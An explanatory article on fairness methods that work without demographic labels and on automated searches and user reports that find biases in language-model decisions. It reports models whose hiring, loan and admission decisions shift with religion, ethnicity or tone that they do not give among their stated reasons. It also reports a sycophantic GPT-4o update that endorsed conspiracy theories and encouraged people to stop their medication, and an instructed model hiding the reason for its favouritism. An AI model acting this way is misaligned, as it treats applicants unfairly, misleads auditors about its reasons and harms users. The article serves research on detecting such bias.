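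The algorithm ignores everyone whose loss is below a threshold and squares the excess for everyone else. With a threshold of 0.5, a loss of 0.7 contributes 0.04 and a loss of 1.5 contributes 1, so training concentrates on the worst predictions.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested DRO on a program that suggests the next word. They had 1,000 online workers retype tweets in either African-American English or standard American English, then used their answers to simulate how the two groups of users would change over time. For the African-American English tweets, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share of users who would stay from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for standard English. The researchers assigned the dialects, so the workers may not have spoken the one they typed.

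However, the worst case may not resemble any real group. A simple variant of DRO minimises the average loss over the fraction α of people with the highest loss. In the example above, with α = 0.1, those 100 people would include all 85 errors, so their error rate would be 85%, compared with 40% for the real group. Training would concentrate on people who have little in common except that the model is wrong about them. Hashimoto and colleagues call their method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions because the people it helps may not be those who have suffered discrimination.

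### Adversarially reweighted learning

In *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (2020), Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues tried to focus on errors that form a pattern. Their method, ARL, trains two models in turn.

1. The learner trains on the task, such as predicting income.
2. The adversary receives each person's recorded features and correct answer, and assigns the person a weight. It trains to give high weights where the learner's loss is high.
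3. The learner trains again, with each person's loss multiplied by that weight.
4. The two models repeat these steps.

Both models work on the same quantity, which the learner minimises and the adversary maximises:

Σ λ(x, y) × loss(x, y)

Here x is a person's features, y is the correct answer and λ is the weight. Every weight is at least 1 and the average is 2, so everyone still counts in training and the adversary controls only half of the total weight.

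This adversary needs no group labels, unlike the one in adversarial debiasing. It is usually a very simple model, so it cannot single out scattered individuals. If most of the unlisted group in the example lived in two postcodes, the adversary could raise the weight of everyone there. The 60 randomly mislabelled people would have less influence than they do when every error counts.

The researchers removed race and sex from three datasets before training the models, then used race and sex to score them. The score, AUC, is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The table gives the lowest AUC for any protected group and, for DRO, uses the better of two versions.

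| Task | Ordinary training | DRO | ARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| Law school admission | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| Reoffending | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.658 |

ARL beat DRO on all three tasks, but compared with ordinary training, it gained about 1 point on two of them and did slightly worse on the third. It helped the smallest group in the income data much more, raising that group's AUC from 0.875 to 0.942.

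Lahoti and colleagues think ARL failed to help on the reoffending data because the other features in those records reveal little about race. A simple program could guess race from them with only 61% accuracy, compared with 90% in the income data and 94% in the law school data. These figures are hard to compare without the group sizes, since always guessing "white" scores well when most people are white. The reoffending records are also known to have wrong labels, which could equally explain the result.

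### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed a simpler method (JTT).

1. Developers train a model in the ordinary way but stop early.
2. They list the training examples it gets wrong.
3. They train a second model from the start, with each of those examples repeated a fixed number of times.

The tests used four datasets in which a misleading clue usually goes with the right answer. For example, most waterbirds appear against water, and few of the blond celebrities are men. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. The last column shows results for group DRO, a version of DRO that uses a group label for every training example.

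| Task | Ordinary training | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| Blond or not blond | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| Toxic or harmless comment | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

On average, JTT closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO. It also lowered overall accuracy, from 95.6% to 88.0% on hair colour.

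The first model misclassified almost 95% of the blond men, the worst-served group in the hair colour data. They made up 0.9% of the data and 9.4% of the errors, so more than nine in ten of the repeated photographs showed someone else. Many showed blond women, probably because only 15% of the photographs in the data show anyone blond and the first model tended not to predict blond hair.

Part of JTT's success may therefore come from making the model more likely to answer "blond". In *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, Seo and Han (2024) took an ordinary model and multiplied its score for each answer by a constant, chosen using a small set of photographs with group labels. Worst-group accuracy on hair colour rose from 34.5% to 82.8% without retraining. JTT reached 75.1% in their tests, and 82.9% with the same adjustment. On the toxic comments, Liu and colleagues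 concede that simply balancing toxic and harmless examples does about as well as group DRO. Neither scaling the scores nor balancing the examples would do much for a group in which the rare answer is correct no more often than in other groups.

### What these methods assume

DRO provides no guarantee for groups smaller than α. Lowering α extends the guarantee to smaller groups, but also to many more arbitrary collections of difficult cases. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) warns that protecting too many subpopulations at once can significantly reduce a model's performance.

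ARL can help a group only if the recorded features or answers give some sign of who belongs to it. Lahoti and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee any benefit without such a sign. Subgroup families have the same limit.

JTT needs the first model to make mistakes on its own training data. *Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) points out that large networks can fit that data almost perfectly, which leaves few or no errors. Developers therefore have to stop training the first model early. On the bird photographs, JTT worked well if they stopped after 40 to 60 passes through the data, and less well if they stopped much sooner or later. *Out of Spuriousity* avoids the problem by clustering the fully trained model's internal vectors. In a hair colour model, these clusters partly matched gender, age and beards, although nobody had given the model those labels.

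All of these methods also rely on correct recorded answers. Lahoti and colleagues changed some of the answers in the income data at random and compared ARL with DRO at α = 0.2. The two performed about equally well until more than 20% of the answers were wrong, after which DRO got much worse.

Random mistakes only dilute the group's share of the errors, as in the first table, but biased records can remove the group from the errors altogether. Suppose the 40 errors in the unlisted group are people who would repay a loan but are refused by a lender's model, and the lender's records wrongly mark them as people who would default. The model's predictions then match the records for all 40, so no method that looks for errors will find them. Lenders' records often have a related gap, because a lender doesn't find out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

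Looking for errors also commits developers to one idea of fairness. Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji (2024), in *A Survey on Fairness Without Demographics*, note that methods for missing demographic attributes generally aim at equal accuracy. If a model correctly predicts that people with low incomes will default more often, those people get no extra weight in training, however few of them the lender approves.

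Most of these methods need group labels to choose settings, such as when to stop training the first model and how often to repeat the examples it gets wrong. Liu and colleagues chose these settings by worst-group accuracy on a separate set of labelled examples. When they used average accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on birds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on hair colour. Ordinary training did better on both in the table above, although its settings were also chosen with group labels.

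A few group labels are enough to choose settings. For the bird photographs, 119 labelled images worked as well as the full labelled set. But someone must first know that the background matters, which Liu and colleagues say may be especially difficult in real applications. ARL is an exception because its developers chose settings by overall AUC, which doesn't require group labels.

### Inferred groups

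Researchers have tried to replace these last labels with groups that a program infers from patterns in the data or in a model's behaviour. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2024) introduced EVaLS, a method that uses no group labels at any stage.

1. Developers take a trained model and divide a set of unused examples into two parts.
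2. From the first part, they select equal numbers of the best-predicted and worst-predicted examples for each answer, and retrain only the model's last layer on them.
3. A program splits the second part into two inferred groups, between which the model's usual clues differ as much as possible in how well they predict the answer. It then divides each group by the correct answer.
4. Developers repeat the second step with different numbers of examples and keep the version with the highest accuracy on its worst inferred group.

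EVaLS reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.4% on birds and 85.3% on hair colour, slightly better than JTT with settings chosen using group labels. In a third test, on photographs of cars with two misleading clues, it scored 82.1%, compared with 73.1% for group DRO. Ghaznavi and colleagues attribute such results to labels that cover only one of the clues.

They tested this explanation on artificial images with two misleading clues, style and colour, and provided labels only for style. A method that retrained on the style labels fell further behind as the link between colour and the right answer grew stronger, which is the Whac-A-Mole problem again. A version of EVaLS that used the style labels only to choose settings did better, and EVaLS with no labels did best, so in this test an incomplete list was worse than no list.

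EVaLS works in a narrow range of cases, however. On the photographs, the share of the minority differed by an average of 28.7 percentage points between the two inferred groups. For the less common answer in the toxic comment data, it differed by only 0.8 points, so the inferred groups were useless for choosing settings. Ghaznavi and colleagues therefore limit EVaLS to cases where a model relies on a misleading clue. Of the datasets here, the toxic comments have the groups most like a list of protected attributes, including Black, Muslim and LGBTQ people. EVaLS may also be unsuitable for a speech recogniser that fails people who stutter because its training data includes few of them, since that failure need not involve a misleading clue.

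Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy, a 2019 tool that infers groups in a different way. It maps the areas of each image that influenced the model's decision, then clusters similar maps. Delzer and Bender deliberately made the conditions hard, with only 1,000 images for training and choosing settings in most datasets and only ten in the smallest groups.

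SpRAy worked well on artificial images in which the misleading clue was a light or dark background. On photographs of faces with a watermark, only 20% of the images it placed in one of the small groups belonged there. When the task was hair colour and the hidden attribute was gender, Delzer and Bender could not get usable labels, and SpRAy often grouped people by background colour instead. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they usually had to draw the clusters by hand, with some idea of what they were looking for.

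Using these labels in place of the true ones generally made corrections less effective, though the results were erratic. Choosing settings was unreliable even with true labels, because the smallest groups had only two images each for that purpose, so accuracy on them could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The study did not test JTT or EVaLS, and larger datasets would be easier, but an unlisted group may well be this small in the data.

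*Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) defines fairness in terms of groups inferred from people's features. It trains one model to sort people into these groups and a separate classifier for each group. Fairness requires each group to have a lower error rate with its own classifier than with a shared one or another group's. This protects an unlisted group only if the sorting happens to keep its members together. If its members make up 5% of every inferred group, every inferred group's average error rate can fall while theirs rises.

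### Scoring on groups that researchers already know

Worst-group accuracy is

min over g in G of accuracy(g)

where G is a list of groups that someone wrote down. A method can do without the list during training and while choosing settings, but researchers still use one to decide whether the method worked.

This has not changed in 2026. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses inferred groups to choose its settings, but its main measure is the lowest accuracy across predefined groups. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) defines its groups by bird type and background, or by car type, background and nearby object. *SAGE* (2026) compares methods on three datasets, again including the waterbird and blond-celebrity datasets.

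Such tests, which hide a known group from a method and then check whether the method helped it, are still a useful first step. But researchers use these groups because ordinary models fail on them badly and for a reason that is easy to describe. An unlisted group might have a smaller disadvantage, or one with several causes. Researchers have also reused the same few datasets for years, so the methods still in use may be those that happen to suit the groups in those datasets, such as blond men and waterbirds on land.

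Lahoti and colleagues point out that developers without demographic data cannot easily tell whether a method has worked in a real application. A lender could use ARL, see overall accuracy rise and never learn whether Dalit applicants had benefited.

A fairer test would keep the groups secret from everyone who designs a method or chooses its settings. A separate organisation could hold the labels and score each method once, after its developers had finished. It should choose attributes without first checking where ordinary models fail, and include some that are hard to predict from the other features. The results should cover every group, including those the method made worse off. They should also compare the method with an ordinary model whose scores for each answer have been adjusted as Seo and Han suggest.

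Researchers could run a first version on the celebrity photographs without collecting new data. Each photograph has 40 yes-or-no labels, of which researchers usually use only hair colour and gender. They could train a hair colour model without any of the other 39, then report its accuracy for people with and without each attribute. Some of these labels are inaccurate, and the lowest of so many results will look bad partly by chance, so researchers should identify the worst group on half of the test photographs and measure its accuracy on the other half. Developers who already know the dataset could still tune a method to it, so a stricter test would need new data.

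For loans or hiring, the organisation would have to recruit enough volunteers from each group for a reliable result, all willing to state their caste, disabilities or immigration status. It would also need outcomes that do not depend on the lender's past decisions, for example from a trial in which the lender approves some applicants at random. Even then, the test would cover only the attributes the organisation thought to ask about. Choosing those attributes at random from a long and varied list would at least give some idea of how a method performs on attributes its developers did not have in mind.

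## Automated search for the categories that matter

Developers can have a language model propose some of the attributes to test instead of choosing them all in advance. The model reads a sample of applications and suggests details that might affect a decision. Software then tests each suggestion by changing that detail and as little else as possible. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built such a search for decisions about whether to interview a job candidate, approve a loan or admit a student. They looked for factors that change a model's decision but don't appear among its stated reasons, because nobody could find these by reading its explanations.

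### From 30 applications to a tested factor

The search works as follows.

1. A program sorts the applications into ten clusters of similar texts and takes three from each.
2. A language model, OpenAI's o3, reads these 30 applications and proposes factors that might sway a biased person. It does not see any decisions by the model under test. For each factor, it writes one instruction for adding the factor to an application and one for removing it.
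3. A second model follows the instructions to write two versions of each application, for example with "He/him" or "She/her" after the candidate's name.
4. A third model checks a sample of these pairs for other differences that could affect the decision. The search drops the factor if fewer than 75% of the pairs pass.
5. The model under test decides on the original applications and explains its reasoning. The search drops any factor that the model cites as a reason in more than 30% of its answers.
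6. The model under test decides on both versions of 200 applications, then of more at each later stage. The search drops factors that have almost no chance of reaching significance, and those that the model cites in more than 30% of the cases where its decision changed.

The search compares the decisions with McNemar's test, which ignores every pair in which both versions get the same answer. If a factor makes no difference, the remaining pairs should split about evenly. Suppose 200 of 2,000 pairs get different answers. In 130 of them the model approves only the version with the factor, and in 70 only the version without it. The effect is

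(130 − 70) ÷ 2,000 = 3 percentage points

and the test statistic is

(130 − 70)² ÷ (130 + 70) = 18

The corresponding p-value, the probability of a split at least this uneven if the factor made no difference, is about 0.00002.

### What the search found

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models from 2025 on 2,500 artificial loan applications, 1,500 artificial student applications and the 1,336 CVs that Karvonen and Marks had used. They reported 52 effects of 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points, although several of these came from testing the same attribute in different ways. The table gives some of the larger effects.

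| Decision | Model | Version it favoured | Effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Claude 4 Sonnet | Woman | 5.1 |
| Hiring | QwQ-32B | Fluent in Spanish | 4.0 |
| Loan | Claude 4 Sonnet | Ethnic minority | 6.0 |
| Loan | Claude 4 Sonnet | Minority religion | 3.7 |
| Loan | Gemma 3 27B | Flawless English | 4.8 |
| Loan | Gemma 3 27B | Formal tone | 4.4 |
| Admission | QwQ-32B | Woman | 6.0 |

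Every gender effect favoured women and every racial effect favoured minorities, the same directions Karvonen and Marks had found when they chose the attributes themselves. Claude approved about 92 more of the 2,500 applications when they mentioned a minority religion. It gave religion as a reason in only 12.4% of the answers where its decision changed. In one pair, it treated the same debt as a serious obstacle in one version and acceptable in the other.

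An audit limited to gender, race and religion would have missed the effects of language and tone, although the Spanish result may still partly reflect ethnicity. In a follow-up with four other models and 200 CVs, fluency in Spanish raised the interview rate by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while French changed it by −0.5 to 2.0 and German by −2.5 to 1.0. This suggests that the models were responding to more than knowledge of a second language, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

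The search deliberately leaves out factors that a model often cites in its answers, including some with the largest effects. Good English raised one model's hiring rate by 21.5 points, but the model cited it in 79% of its answers. The search also reported no effect of religion on loan decisions for the other six models because they cited religion too often, which does not mean that they treated religions equally. Grok 4.1 Fast has no reported effects in admissions because it openly discussed most of the proposed factors. It wrote, for example, that a student who was probably from a minority "adds diversity value". Someone auditing for unfair treatment should keep these factors, since a model can openly cite religion and still treat people unfairly because of it.

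### The cost of testing more factors

If a search tests 100 factors that make no difference and accepts any p-value below 0.05, about five will pass by chance. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore use the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of factors tested. For a test to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, the effect must be at least about

(z + 0.84) × √(d ÷ n)

where n is the number of pairs and d is the share of pairs with different decisions. The value of z depends on the required p-value and rises from 1.96 for one factor to 3.48 for 100. The table shows the smallest effects that the search can reliably detect when d is 20%.

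| Factors tested | p-value required | Smallest effect, 200 pairs | Smallest effect, 1,600 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 8.9 points | 3.1 points |
| 10 | 0.005 | 11.5 points | 4.1 points |
| 50 | 0.001 | 13.1 points | 4.6 points |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 13.7 points | 4.8 points |

With 1,600 pairs, the chance of detecting a 3-point effect is about 76% when one factor is tested, but about 21% when 100 are. The number of pairs affects this chance even more than the number of factors does.

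This makes paired tests useful for small groups. A lender with 40 non-binary applicants cannot measure a modest gap in their approval rate, but it can write "non-binary" into 1,600 applications. That works only for factors that could plausibly appear in any application. A surname common among Dalits, for example, makes sense only for applicants with Indian names. If only 200 applications qualify and the search tests 100 factors, it will probably miss any effect much smaller than 13.7 points. Adding such a factor to every application would produce odd combinations, and the search sometimes produces them, such as a Hindu applicant called Miguel Garcia.

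In one test, Arcuschin and colleagues checked 281 factors in an older model's loan decisions, which lowered the required p-value to 0.00018. The model favoured women by 2.2 points (p = 0.003) and African Americans by 1.8 points (p = 0.002), so neither effect counted as significant. They suggest that the biases an earlier study found in debates and career advice may not appear in loan decisions, but the strict threshold explains the result at least as well. They also applied the threshold inconsistently, listing a financial factor with a p-value of 0.001 as significant.

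A developer could avoid some of this loss by using half the applications to choose the ten most promising factors and the other half to test only those. Running the search more than once would also help. In five runs on one model's loan decisions, the search found a gender effect every time, an effect of English proficiency four times, and an effect of minority ethnicity only twice.

### Who proposes the categories

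In other automated methods, people choose more of the categories. Pan, Raj and Zhu (2026), in *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*, had three small models write tens of thousands of stories about characters in 87 everyday places. Another model listed each character's traits, and a program identified traits that were more common for some identities than for others. The program linked Black characters with being entrepreneurs and Asian characters with struggling to communicate. The traits came from a model, but the researchers had fixed the identities: women and men, four races, and Buddhists, Christians, Jews and Muslims. Because Hindus were not on the list, the method could not discover a stereotype about them.

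Pan and colleagues report between 113 and 968 associations per identity in each setting, but many could be due to chance, so the results are better treated as suggestions to test than as established biases. They count a trait as associated with an identity if its p-value is below 0.05 and it is more common for that identity than for at least one other. Of every 1,000 traits unrelated to identity, about 50 would meet the p-value requirement. With four races, one trait can also count as associated with three of them.

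BiasLens, which Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets*, compares concepts inside a model. The user chooses all the concepts: a target, such as "surgery", and a pair to compare, such as public and private insurance. For each concept, the method finds a direction in the model's activations, much like the race and gender directions that other researchers remove. It pushes the activations along this direction and records which of the model's internal features change. The result is one vector per concept, and the score is

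|cos(target, first concept) − cos(target, second concept)|

where cos measures how closely two vectors point the same way. In a small model, Gemma 2 2B, "surgery" scored 0.113 for public versus private insurance, 0.085 for male versus female and 0.030 for white versus Black.

The score has no sign, so it does not show which kind of insurance the model associates more closely with surgery. Nor does it establish that the model would give patients different advice. Its agreement with measures of behaviour is also inconsistent. For Llama 3.1 8B, its correlation with four such measures ranged from 1.00 to −0.94, based on only six concepts. Its main advantage is speed, since a comparison takes minutes and needs no test set. A developer could quickly check the model's associations with caste, but would first have to identify caste as a category to check.

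*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) also fixed the attributes: two sexes, four races and four religions. A language model then invented topics and questions. The model under test answered each question three times for every value of the attribute, and a judge model scored the answers for bias. The search kept the questions that produced the most bias and generated more on similar topics. When a co-founder asked for an email proposing a fair division of a company, Grok 4 suggested a 40% share for a man and an equal third for a woman.

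More than 65% of the final questions about sex produced a biased answer from at least one of nine leading models of 2025. The search selected questions to elicit bias, so this figure does not measure how often users encounter it in ordinary conversations. Generating the questions cost about $150 per attribute, excluding manual filtering, so model costs are little reason to stop at sex, race and religion.

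*BiasScope* (2026) looks for biases in models that grade other models' answers. It starts with a library of known biases, which a teacher model extends.

### What a proposing model can miss

Arcuschin and colleagues go furthest in letting a model choose the attributes, but they still guide it by prompting o3 to look for factors that should not affect a decision, such as "protected attributes". Finding gender, race and religion is therefore weak evidence that the search would find a group that most lists omit. The 52 results include no effect of caste, disability or sexual orientation. The models may have treated these groups equally, a filter may have removed these factors, or o3 may never have proposed them.

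The prompt also requires each factor to be a contrast between two named classes. It bans "other" and labels containing "non-", which, read literally, rules out "non-binary". For religion, the search compared the majority with minorities as a whole. When Arcuschin and colleagues supplied specific pairs based on an earlier study, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured Muslims over Jews by 5.7 points and Buddhists over Hindus by 4.8. The search's comparison could not have found either effect, because both are differences between minorities. Developers can rewrite the prompt if they notice the problem.

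Thirty examples may also be too few. If 1% of applications mention a career break due to illness, a random sample of 30 has a 74% chance of containing none. Sampling from clusters could improve the odds if these applications resemble each other in other ways. The proposing model could still suggest the factor without seeing an example, but only from its general knowledge, which may have the same gaps as existing lists.

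Sometimes the search proposes a factor it cannot test. It proposed age in hiring, but adding 20 years of work to make a candidate look older also gave them more experience. Every sampled pair failed the quality check, so the search dropped age. Across the three tasks, it dropped 42% of the proposed factors for problems like this. Age would be easier to test in the loan applications, which state it directly.

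To test the whole method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favour certain applicants and hide the reason. The search detected 34 of the 40 hidden biases. But they based these biases on factors the search had already generated, so the result does not show whether it can generate the relevant factors unaided. A harder test would use biases chosen by people outside the project, including members of groups that the usual lists omit.

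The search can also find a factor without revealing whom it harms. For example, it might find an effect of location, but linking that effect to caste would require other data.

A well-measured effect is not necessarily unfair. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic change in decisions and leave it to others to judge whether the change is fair. A lender could argue that careful writing is a sign of reliability, while a critic could reply that it mostly reflects schooling. McNemar's test cannot be used to settle that disagreement or to determine which groups deserve protection.

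### Reports from the people affected

Users can report problems that neither a system's developers nor an automated search looked for. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users complained that it agreed with almost anything. It endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. According to *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI had not recognised the problem before release. It withdrew the update about a week later.

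However, the complaints identified a missing kind of harm rather than a missing group. They also spread easily because the problem affected nearly everyone and produced funny or shocking screenshots. Dai, Raji and colleagues point out that a fault affecting few users may never attract such attention. They propose permanent reporting systems that combine complaints about a particular AI system, and they know of none in mainstream use.

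Reports to the US vaccine safety system helped show that heart inflammation after some COVID-19 vaccines was most common in teenage boys and young men. Investigators could find this group because the reports included age and sex.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a statistical test for such patterns. It checks whether a group's share of the reports is at least β times its share of the people who use the system. If members of the group are at most b times as ready as average to report a harm, then

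the group's risk of harm ÷ the average risk ≥ β ÷ b

Suppose people aged 60 and over make up 20% of a lender's applicants but send 35% of the complaints, so β is 1.75. If they are at most 1.25 times as ready to complain as the average applicant, their risk is at least 1.4 times the average. With only a fraction of the original mortgage and vaccine data, the method found groups that researchers already knew were worse off.

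The test can fail if the people harmed rarely complain, and some, such as undocumented immigrants, may have good reason not to. Before any debiasing, the invented lender in the first section refused 160 of its 200 older applicants and 240 of its 800 younger ones. If 7.5% of the refused older applicants and 20% of the refused younger ones complained, the lender would receive 12 complaints from older people and 48 from younger people. Older people would then account for 20% of complaints, the same as their share of applicants, so the test would not detect the disparity. The test also requires someone to record who belongs to each group and to know the group's share of all users.

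People can still use a written complaint to suggest a category that no form includes. If several refused applicants suspect that their surnames counted against them, the lender can have surname tested by the automated search, which also accepts factors that people propose. Tested alone, surname would need a p-value below 0.05, compared with 0.0005 if it were one of 100 factors tested.

But people can only report what they notice. Gemma 3 27B rejected a casually worded application for a holiday loan and approved the same request in formal language. The stated reason for the refusal was that a holiday was a poor use of borrowed money, so the applicant would have had no reason to complain about the effect of tone.
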